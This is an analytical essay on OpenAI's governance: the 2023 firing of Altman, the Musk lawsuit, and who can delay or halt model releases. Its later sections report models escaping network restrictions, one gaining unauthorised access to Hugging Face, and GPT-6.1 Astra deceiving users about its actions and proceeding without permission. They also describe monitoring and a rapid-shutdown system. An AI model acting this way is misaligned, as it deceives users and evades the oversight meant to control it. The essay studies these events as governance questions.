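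The same order shows how a court treats second-hand claims. McCauley had answered questions in her deposition about a newspaper article on Altman's removal. The judge excluded the passages quoting it because the article's author did not testify at the trial and so could not be cross-examined. Directors are free to listen to hearsay, and would learn very little if they refused, but they also cannot question a source who is not in the room.

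### How Musk v. Altman ended

The trial did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the board. On 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury unanimously decided, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not decide the allegations. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed those claims. They concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and alleged unjust enrichment, so even a victory for Musk might not have settled what Altman told his directors in 2023.

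Musk immediately promised to appeal, and some headlines reported that he had already appealed. A party can normally appeal only once a whole case is over, and parts of this one are still open, so on 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal review that follows the case into August 2026, found that she had not yet done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did bring an appeal against OpenAI, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

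If Musk appeals, he will have to overcome the jury's finding on when the time limit ran out. The judge said after the verdict that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding, Goldman reported. Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still before her, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate.

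## The power to dismiss a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. Four of the six voted to dismiss him and told him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four were leaving the board.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), models when formal authority, the right to decide, brings real authority. One of its examples is a board of directors and the management under it.

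In their model, a board and its management must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody studies them. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and management with probability e. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise, it approves whatever an informed management proposes, because a blind choice could be much worse. Management therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e. If part-time directors learn enough in one case out of five, and full-time managers in nine out of ten, management decides 72% of the time. The directors decide only 20% of the time, even though they could overrule management every time. In the remaining 8% of cases, nobody knows enough to act.

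How much the board loses depends on how closely its aims match management's. Suppose management's favourite project is worth, on average, a fraction α of what the board's own favourite is worth to the board. The board can then expect E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible result, before counting the effort of finding out. With the same probabilities, that is 85% if α is 0.9, but only 34% if α is 0.2. Directors who suspect that their chief executive's aims differ from their own therefore have the most to gain from learning about the company for themselves, though overload and urgency make this harder. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

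Dismissing a chief executive fits this model less well, because the directors do not need a proposal from management. The basic model also leaves out the possibility that subordinates quit, which Aghion and Tirole say becomes relevant when the superior's choice would impose a large loss on those subordinates. OpenAI's directors had not found out how many of the staff would quit over the dismissal. Even Ilya Sutskever, who worked with the staff every day, said in his deposition that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way".

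### Friday to Tuesday

Altman joined a video call with the board from a Las Vegas hotel on Friday. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as recounted in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call. The other directors also removed him from the board, but wanted him to stay as OpenAI's president.

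The public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The statement gave no example. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

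Brockman resigned that day, telling staff in a message, "based on today's news, i quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned the same night. If the directors had counted on Pachocki to support Sutskever's account of Altman, they lost him within hours.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Altman had flown home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" (The New Yorker, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). His phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. In one tense call the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the line remembered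 him answering, "I can't change my personality."

Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday, wearing a guest badge, to negotiate. By then Murati was working to bring him back. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

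On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and to resign. They said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever signed too.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an investigation into what had happened. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

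#### The talks with Anthropic

Over the weekend, while Murati was still interim chief executive, the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever described the proposal in his deposition but did not know which side had approached the other. News reports that week said that the directors had approached Dario Amodei and that he had turned them down.

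Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not name. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately.

A merger with Anthropic would have given the directors the permanent successor they badly needed, one who understood the technology and had led research at OpenAI. But the merged company would have needed OpenAI's staff and Microsoft's computers. Staff who were demanding Altman's return had little reason to follow a man who had left to compete with them. Anthropic's investors included Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, so Microsoft had no obvious reason to keep supplying the computers.

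### What each side could threaten

According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's board had only six members by November because the directors had been unable to agree on new ones as others left. Four people were therefore enough to act, and once they had removed Altman and Brockman, those four held every seat. Investors and employees had no vote on the nonprofit's board, so Altman could not lawfully return until the directors agreed. In exchange for agreeing, they got the investigation, a seat for D'Angelo, and a new board without Altman or Brockman. Willison still thought that Altman had been "made the king", since the board had tried to fire him and he was back within days.

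Their majority was also fragile, which may partly explain the hurry. Willison (2023) quoted an argument by the writer Gwern that Altman, by pushing Toner out over an article she had written, could have gained a temporary majority and used it to appoint friendly directors. Altman would have needed Sutskever's vote, because without Toner, he and Brockman would have had only two votes out of five. If Sutskever had sided with D'Angelo and McCauley, Altman's critics would still have had a majority of one. But Sutskever had told Altman that he supported, or had at one point supported, asking Toner to leave, so Altman had some reason to count on him. The directors who wanted Altman out could not be sure they would still have four votes in the spring.

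Investors had leverage over the board because they supplied money and computing power. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI but had delivered only part of it, Fortune (2023) reported that weekend. OpenAI also trained its models on Microsoft's machines. Even without a threat from Microsoft, a board that planned to run OpenAI without Altman had to consider whether the rest of the money would arrive, and on what terms.

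Staff could leave, and the directors could not have replaced them because few people can do their work. Employees still have this leverage. In October 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used a set of Slack messages to describe another internal dispute.

The pending sale of employee shares gave staff a financial reason to use their leverage. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees with shares usually have a financial reason to stay at a company, because they lose money by leaving. That week, an engineer who hoped to sell $1 million of shares could also lose that money by staying quiet, if enough colleagues left, so the best outcome for that engineer was to threaten to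 leave without having to follow through.

### How a job offer turns discontent into a mass departure

Most people who dislike a decision at work do not resign over it. They might if enough of their colleagues did, since leaving as a group is somewhat safer and there is little point in staying at an empty company. Sociologists use the term "threshold" for the number of others who must act before a person will join them.

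A hypothetical company has 100 employees, and nearly all of them are unhappy that the board has dismissed the chief executive. Someone circulates a letter whose signers threaten to quit. The table shows how many signatures each group needs to see before its members will sign, first when they have no other job in prospect, and then after a rival promises to hire everyone. The promise lowers each threshold by ten, or to zero if it was below ten.

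| Employees in the group | Signatures needed without the offer | Signatures needed with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | Will never sign | Will never sign |

Without the offer, only the first five people sign, because the next group is waiting for ten signatures. With the offer, the first two groups sign at once, which makes twenty. That is enough for the group of thirty to sign, and the resulting fifty signatures are more than enough for the group of forty. The board now sees ninety names instead of five, although nobody has become any angrier.

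A small difference in the offer can greatly change how many people sign. If the offer lowered the thresholds by only four, the second group would still need six signatures but see five, so the letter would stall, whereas lowering them by five would lead all ninety to sign.

The offer also makes the letter more believable. Signing is easy, so a board might doubt that ninety people would carry out a threat that left them out of work, but it can't easily doubt them if they could start a similar job on Monday. Microsoft's offer probably had both effects. The three researchers who resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had made any promises, behaved like the group with a threshold of zero.

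This affects how to read OpenAI's own account. In May 2024 Taylor, by then the chair, pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. That is true, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how strongly people felt, or of what they would have done if the directors had explained themselves or Microsoft had stayed out of it. When an interviewer asked Altman in November 2026 why some 700 people had threatened to resign, he said OpenAI had brought together people motivated by the same mission, and did not credit any single thing or himself in particular, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Both explanations could be right, because a shared mission would also lower people's thresholds for signing if they believed that OpenAI could not pursue it without him.

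### Why Altman's critics took his side

According to BGR, Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders had brought "grave concerns" about Altman to the board. The directors got almost no public support from such leaders that week, and Murati and Sutskever, who had told them the most, both signed the letter against them.

Murati's case is easier to explain, since by her own account she had wanted Altman to stay. A technology chief can tell a board that the chief executive plays colleagues off against each other because she wants the board to make him stop. Murati might have said less if she had known that the directors would treat her screenshots as grounds for dismissal. They seem to have taken her complaint about how Altman behaved as support for removing him, and nobody checked whether she wanted that before they made her interim chief executive.

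This explanation doesn't fit Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed and had written the memo that argued for it. He gave his reason in a public post on Monday, writing that he regretted his part in the board's actions, had never meant to harm OpenAI, and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". His deposition is consistent with this. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Sutskever testified that its destruction would definitely not have served the mission at that point, but he did not say that he had come to trust Altman.

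When a lawyer asked whether he had been worried about losing his shares in OpenAI, he said no. His answer is weak evidence, because he still held a stake in the company at the time and few people would admit to such a worry. But his public explanation makes sense without a hidden motive. On Thursday he was deciding whether OpenAI should continue with or without Altman, and by Monday he thought it would not survive without Altman.

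Toner has argued that this was a false choice. In her 2024 podcast interview, she said staff had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the end of the company. She added that people were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. The settlement partly supports her first point, because Altman did not get a board made up entirely of his own choices. Her second point is harder to test, because either fear or sincere support could explain why people signed a letter that their colleagues could read.

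### Whether collapse could have served the mission

The staff letter accused the directors of saying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner had said something similar in a meeting with executives, and Sutskever remembered her words as even more direct than those quoted in the letter.

She explained the remark in an interview with The Wall Street Journal two weeks after the settlement. Fortune (2023) reported that one of OpenAI's lawyers had told the directors they would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart, and that she took this as an "intimidation tactic" to make them resign. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* describes her remark as a reply to that tactic. She said the board had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI.

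Her statement was a correct reply to the lawyer. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owed their duty to its mission, and had no duty to keep a particular company alive in all circumstances. There is also a tactical argument for saying so. If everyone knows a board will give up anything to save the company, anyone who can credibly threaten the company can control the board.

As a plan for that weekend, it was much weaker. Letting OpenAI collapse would have served the mission only if two things were true:

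1. OpenAI under Altman was worse for humanity than no OpenAI.
2. Its researchers and technology would not simply carry on somewhere less careful.

Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission. One would be if the company were about to release something catastrophic that nobody could rebuild elsewhere, but nobody has suggested that OpenAI was in that position in 2023. The directors had evidence about Altman's candour, which is far from evidence that a catastrophic release was imminent. Microsoft's offer also meant that the staff could have rebuilt OpenAI's technology elsewhere. They would have worked together for Altman at a company that already had a licence to much of that technology. Its directors owed their duty to shareholders, and no nonprofit board would have had any say over the staff's work.

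### Could the directors have won?

There are at least three explanations for the directors' defeat: they were inexperienced, they communicated badly, or OpenAI's structure meant that no board could have won. All three fit what happened, so a more useful way to compare them is to consider what each predicts would have happened if the directors had given their reasons on the first day.

If poor communication was the main problem, giving reasons for the dismissal should have changed the result. Staff would have argued among themselves over the weekend instead of uniting against a board that would not explain itself. In the threshold model, persuading the fifteen employees in the second group not to sign would have been enough. The letter would have stopped at five names, even with the job offer, because the next group was waiting for ten. But the people most inclined to sign early were probably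 also the least inclined to believe the directors.

If the board's inexperience was the problem, publishing its reasons alone would have helped for only about a day, because they rested partly on stories that nobody had checked. If the directors had published the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out, Lightcap, the supposed source, could have denied it by the evening. An experienced board would have warned Microsoft in confidence, made sure that the interim chief executive supported the decision, and had a permanent successor in mind. It might also have waited until Thrive had bought the employees' shares, or got Thrive to promise to buy them regardless.

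If the structural explanation is right, giving reasons for the dismissal would have made no difference. Microsoft would still have had the computers, staff would still have had shares to sell, and both would have wanted Altman back whatever he had told his directors. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote that weekend that OpenAI's structure "was basically a time bomb", because a nonprofit that depends on one company for most of its money and computing power has in effect given that company control. In their Economist article, the former directors Toner and McCauley similarly argued that OpenAI could not be relied on to govern itself and that outside legislation was needed.

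Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence against blaming the dismissal's failure entirely on poor communication. They knew the board's reasons better than anybody and still signed the employees' letter. But they signed on Monday, when most of their colleagues had heard no reasons and the company was close to collapse. Their signatures do not show that the revolt would have happened if the other 700 had known on Friday what they knew. The directors also gave Nadella no reason to hesitate before backing Altman, though he might have backed him anyway. Nadella said in interviews on Monday that they had told Microsoft of nothing Altman had done beyond a breakdown in communication.

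The directors had some reason to say so little. Much of their evidence came from Murati, and publishing it would have exposed their own interim chief executive as the source. Accusing Altman of specific lies could also have led to a lawsuit. But two of Toner's complaints, about the ChatGPT launch and the OpenAI Startup Fund, did not depend on Murati or the memo, so the directors could have included them in Friday's statement. Taylor and Summers defended OpenAI against the first complaint in 2024, saying that the model behind ChatGPT had already been out for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen its success, The Decoder reported. The directors would still have been better off arguing about whether that defense was good enough than about why they refused to explain themselves.

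OpenAI's structure made the directors' task very hard because it gave them the right to dismiss Altman but not the money, computers or staff to run the company afterwards. They had to persuade other people to provide these, and had prepared almost nothing to persuade them with. A better-prepared board might have kept Altman out, though I doubt its chances would have been much better than even. Giving reasons for the dismissal on the first day would probably not have been enough without that preparation.

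In a November 2026 interview with The Verge, Toner said that of course she would vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, which is why she favours different structures and a say for more people. This is a good argument for a board that can dismiss a chief executive, but it does not show that the 2023 board went about it well. OpenAI, relying on the WilmerHale review, maintains that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman but went about it badly.

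### Thinking Machines and Nvidia

Murati later faced a leadership dispute as chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab. On 14 January 2026, she announced that the company had parted ways with its technology chief, Barret Zoph. About an hour later, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Zoph, along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher. Accounts of the cause differed, and involved both Zoph's conduct and the company's direction.

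The departing staff had jobs waiting for them, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023, but Murati kept her job. One difference is that Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, while Murati's laboratory lost three senior people at once. That is a serious blow to a small laboratory, but the rest of the staff can carry on. A chief executive in a dispute with a technology chief also starts from a stronger position than a board in a dispute with a chief executive, because she is still running the company the next day.

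On 12 November 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect after leading the company for 33 years. It gave no reason, 中国企业家杂志 noted, and put its finance chief in charge while it looked for a successor. Huang's supporters in Silicon Valley said that the board had forced him out and that his mistake was not controlling it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Techlords and Billionaires Mobilize for Jensen Huang Restoration*. Huang returned before the end of the month, after the stock market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him, as thezvi recounts in *AI #196*.

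OpenAI's unusual structure cannot fully explain what happened in 2023, because Nvidia's directors did not depend on a single investor for money and computing power and had no nonprofit mission to defend. Both boards removed a celebrated founder without saying what he had done, which left everyone who stood to lose money to assume he had done nothing wrong. OpenAI had no listed shares at the time, so its directors had a weekend before the pressure became overwhelming. If the company goes public, a future board will face that pressure as soon as the market opens.

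## Who can delay or stop a model

A board that objects to a single model can delay it without replacing the chief executive, if the board has the right to do so and learns of the problem in time. Few boards would want to try replacing a chief executive after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned within days.

### Advice, consultation, veto and approval

People with a say over a model can have one of four powers:

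- Advice: they can give an opinion, and whoever decides can ignore it.
- Consultation: whoever decides must ask for their opinion first, but can still ignore it.
- Veto: they can stop a model that would otherwise go ahead.
- Approval: the model cannot go ahead until they agree.

A veto and a right of approval both let a committee block a model, but they differ when the committee does nothing. Suppose a company sends a committee test results on Wednesday for a model it plans to release on Friday, and no member reads them in time. The company can release the model if the committee has only a veto, but it has to wait if it needs the committee's approval. A right of approval is better for busy directors because it gives the company a reason to make sure they read the results.

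A check just before public release can protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training, testing or use by the company's own staff.

### How a safety decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It deals only with "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

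OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold for one of these dangers. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The framework and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describe most of the steps that lead to a release:

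1. The Safety Advisory Group approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm.
2. Staff test the model and write one report on whether it has crossed a threshold and another on how well its safeguards work.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
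5. The SSC oversees the decision and, since 2025, can halt the release.

The Safety Advisory Group can therefore only advise on a release, while the leadership can approve it. The SSC's power is harder to classify. The Delaware Department of Justice described a power to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release", which sounds like a veto. Not For Private Gain describes a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Only the contract could settle which description is correct, and it is private.

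Under its rule for Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI also writes that standard. The halt would be a stronger check if someone outside management had to approve the standard. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would approve its safety framework, so the committee may already have this role. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had intended to add the Critical safeguards before any model reached that level, but had not done so by September 2026.

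In May 2026, OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The company says it will keep using the older framework where its own practices go further than the law. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework mostly covers publicly released models and has no rule about halting development at the Critical threshold. California can penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, but probably not for breaking a rule that appears only in the older one.

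### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model can go ahead. In 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan the Responsible Scaling Officer. He also leads the company's scientific work as chief science officer.

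If the two executives decide to proceed, they must first share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy does not require directors to approve a particular model, though they must approve changes to the policy itself. A majority of directors could still overrule the chief executive, as at any company, but once notified they would have to organise that majority before the release.

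Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, researchers test models for "critical capability levels", and when a model approaches one, an internal council such as the AGI Safety Council reviews the response plan. A model that has reached a critical level needs a safety review before public release. The framework's September 2025 update extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework does not give Alphabet's directors a vote, so a dispute on one of these councils would normally reach them only if an executive chose to raise it.

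OpenAI's directors have the clearest right to stop a release, largely because two attorneys general insisted on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three developers' policies that included only an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

### How the SSC gained its power

When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, the committee could make recommendations to the full board but had no power to stop a model (OpenAI, 2024). Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led it. The other five members were senior employees, so six of the nine were either Altman, the chief executive, or people who worked for him.

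In September 2024, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and the employee members from its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. But it would exercise this authority "along with the full board", and OpenAI did not explain whether the committee could act alone. If it needed the board's agreement, Altman, who was still a director, could vote against a delay.

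Under the conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit and can now halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. A new model could write down too little of its reasoning for anyone to monitor it well and still not count as High or Critical. Before 2025, OpenAI's managers could have answered the committee's objections by pointing out that the model was within the thresholds.

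### Two requests for delay

Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the SSC made the two formal requests for delay that Kolter described in court on 12 May 2026. OpenAI has not said publicly which models were involved or how long it delayed them. It is also unclear whether the SSC made the requests before its power increased in October 2025, and whether OpenAI would have delayed the models anyway.

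The two delays could be much stronger or weaker evidence depending on these details. A week's delay to a minor update and three months' delay to OpenAI's most important model would each count as one request. Kolter reported a lack of pushback, which could mean that managers respect the committee or that it had asked for little. He testified two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so his testimony doesn't cover how the committee behaved afterwards.

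The delays caused by the committee's requests for more data may be more informative. OpenAI waited for the answers, so it seems to have treated the committee's final review as close to a right of approval, at least in those cases.

Directors often don't know enough to veto a model, but they can still ask for more data, and they can do so without accusing anyone of carelessness. However, managers choose who runs the extra test and how, and more data is not always better evidence.

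Suppose the directors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. They ask for another test, which finds such a flaw half the time and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 models like this one, 20 have the flaw and the test catches 10 of them. If the test finds nothing, the model is one of the other 90, of which 10 have the flaw, so the risk is still about 11%. A second test that is equally good but misses flaws for unrelated reasons would reduce the risk to about 6%. A near copy of the first test might not reduce it at all.

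Directors who would accept a risk of no more than 5% should therefore refuse the model even after two clean tests. They are more likely to refuse if they wrote down the limit beforehand. Otherwise, they may keep asking questions until everyone is tired of waiting, and then approve a model they would have refused at the start. A formal refusal also has to come with reasons and conditions that later directors can look up, whereas a request for data may delay the release without leaving any record.

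### Whether part-time directors can use the power

The SSC's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own, and their workload has grown quickly. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra ready less than a month after releasing Astra. If a member needed 25 hours to review each major release properly, monthly releases would take 300 hours a year, or more than seven full working weeks, not counting time spent on training runs or internal tests.

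Part-time directors can still use a veto well if management has to prove that a model is safe, because they can then refuse the model without finding a flaw themselves. They might refuse it because nobody has tested it for deception, or because its safety report covers an earlier version. Kolter and Paul Christiano are well qualified to notice such gaps.

Directors on OpenAI's safety committee are much less able to look for problems that nobody has reported, which takes time and access to the company's systems. In 2024, OpenAI promised to retain outside experts to support the committee, including former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Such experts are useful, but the company was to retain them, and Joyce was already advising it on security. The committee would probably benefit more from two or three full-time analysts whom it hires itself, and whom OpenAI's executives cannot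 dismiss, than from another eminent director.

### The 2026 reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams

The people who supply the SSC's evidence changed in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety work, announced he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department would come under Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was vital for safety engineers to have a say much earlier in designing, building and launching models.

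The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both accounts describe separate leaders for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about whether these people still form a team.

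It matters more to the SSC that one vice president, Glaese, now leads both research and safety. She can get a problem fixed early, without a fight between departments. But she can also settle a serious disagreement between the two herself, and the committee may learn only what she decided. With separate leaders, the disagreement would have to go to somebody more senior, and directors might hear about it. The committee could avoid this problem by meeting Jain regularly without Glaese or Altman present.

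OpenAI's management announced the reorganisation in a memo to staff. No public record shows whether management consulted the SSC, though the committee oversees the company's safety practices and the changes affected nearly everyone who carries them out.

### Who decided the pauses of August and September

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which work could resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

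OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

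The Preparedness Framework limited management's choices by requiring it to halt development of a Critical model. But OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue if it met the company's new security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level.

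OpenAI could argue that by then it had specified the safeguards its framework required, since it had described many of them on 18 August. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance. The objection is fair, because a company that sets its safety standard while an expensive training run is waiting has a strong reason to choose one it can meet soon.

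Two executives, Glaese and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, explained the August pause to the press. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the SSC or the board, so it does not make clear whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

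OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September. The model used a configuration error to do this and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

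OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a model quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company introduced on 9 November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the job is safe enough. The job must also get permission from Control Room before producing output. If a monitoring system triggers a shutdown of the job, Control Room rejects further requests and the model stops within 35 seconds. Every job also stops if Control Room itself fails.

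Directors cannot act in 35 seconds and should not try. They can contribute more to the decision to restart, which requires judgement and is rarely as urgent. OpenAI has not said who decided to resume training in August or October. It could require the SSC to approve restarting any frontier training paused for safety reasons, with a deadline of perhaps three days because idle computers are expensive. The engineers who most want to continue would then have to convince someone who does not depend on the result.

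### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive to users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI said that its decision to shelve the model was separate from the September training pause. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This account is plausible and suggests that management made the decision. Jain's explanation did not involve the SSC, and there is no public evidence that the committee demanded the shelving. It could not have been one of Kolter's two requests, because he testified in May, before the model was shelved.

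The decision shows that OpenAI's safety staff can persuade its executives to give up a release. But giving up this release was a fairly small sacrifice, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Executives might be harder to persuade if a competitor were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell. A board's veto would matter most in those circumstances, and it is still unknown how OpenAI's would work.

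### The new reviews

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that it could not yet make safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

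Thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who would approve a training run. All three work for Altman. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run does not rest with a single level of management.

Having directors approve every run would be impractical. But the guidelines also ask for written dissents, in which staff explain in advance how a run could go wrong. OpenAI could send these to the SSC unedited. A director could read an engineer's short dissent in a few minutes, and it would be more useful than another summary of the reasons for going ahead.

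OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI says its stricter requirements slow down releases.

This is a clear improvement on a check that comes only before release. Employees give a model access to much more than it has during research, so moving it to internal use may be the more dangerous step. The policy is weaker on the role of people who might disagree with management. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the SSC. The word "may" might only mean that minor decisions don't need senior attention. But it also lets management choose which decisions to send for review, and a committee can't veto a decision it hasn't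 seen.

A better rule would list the decisions that must always go to the committee. The list could start with the first internal use of any model close to a Critical threshold and any case in which leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

### A model that does harm before release

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so the SSC could not have stopped it by halting a release. The High threshold would not have helped much either, because the safeguards it requires are mostly for release. The Critical threshold applies during development, but OpenAI first has to realise how capable the model is, and it often learns this from tests that are themselves dangerous.

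The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left the models without proper isolation.

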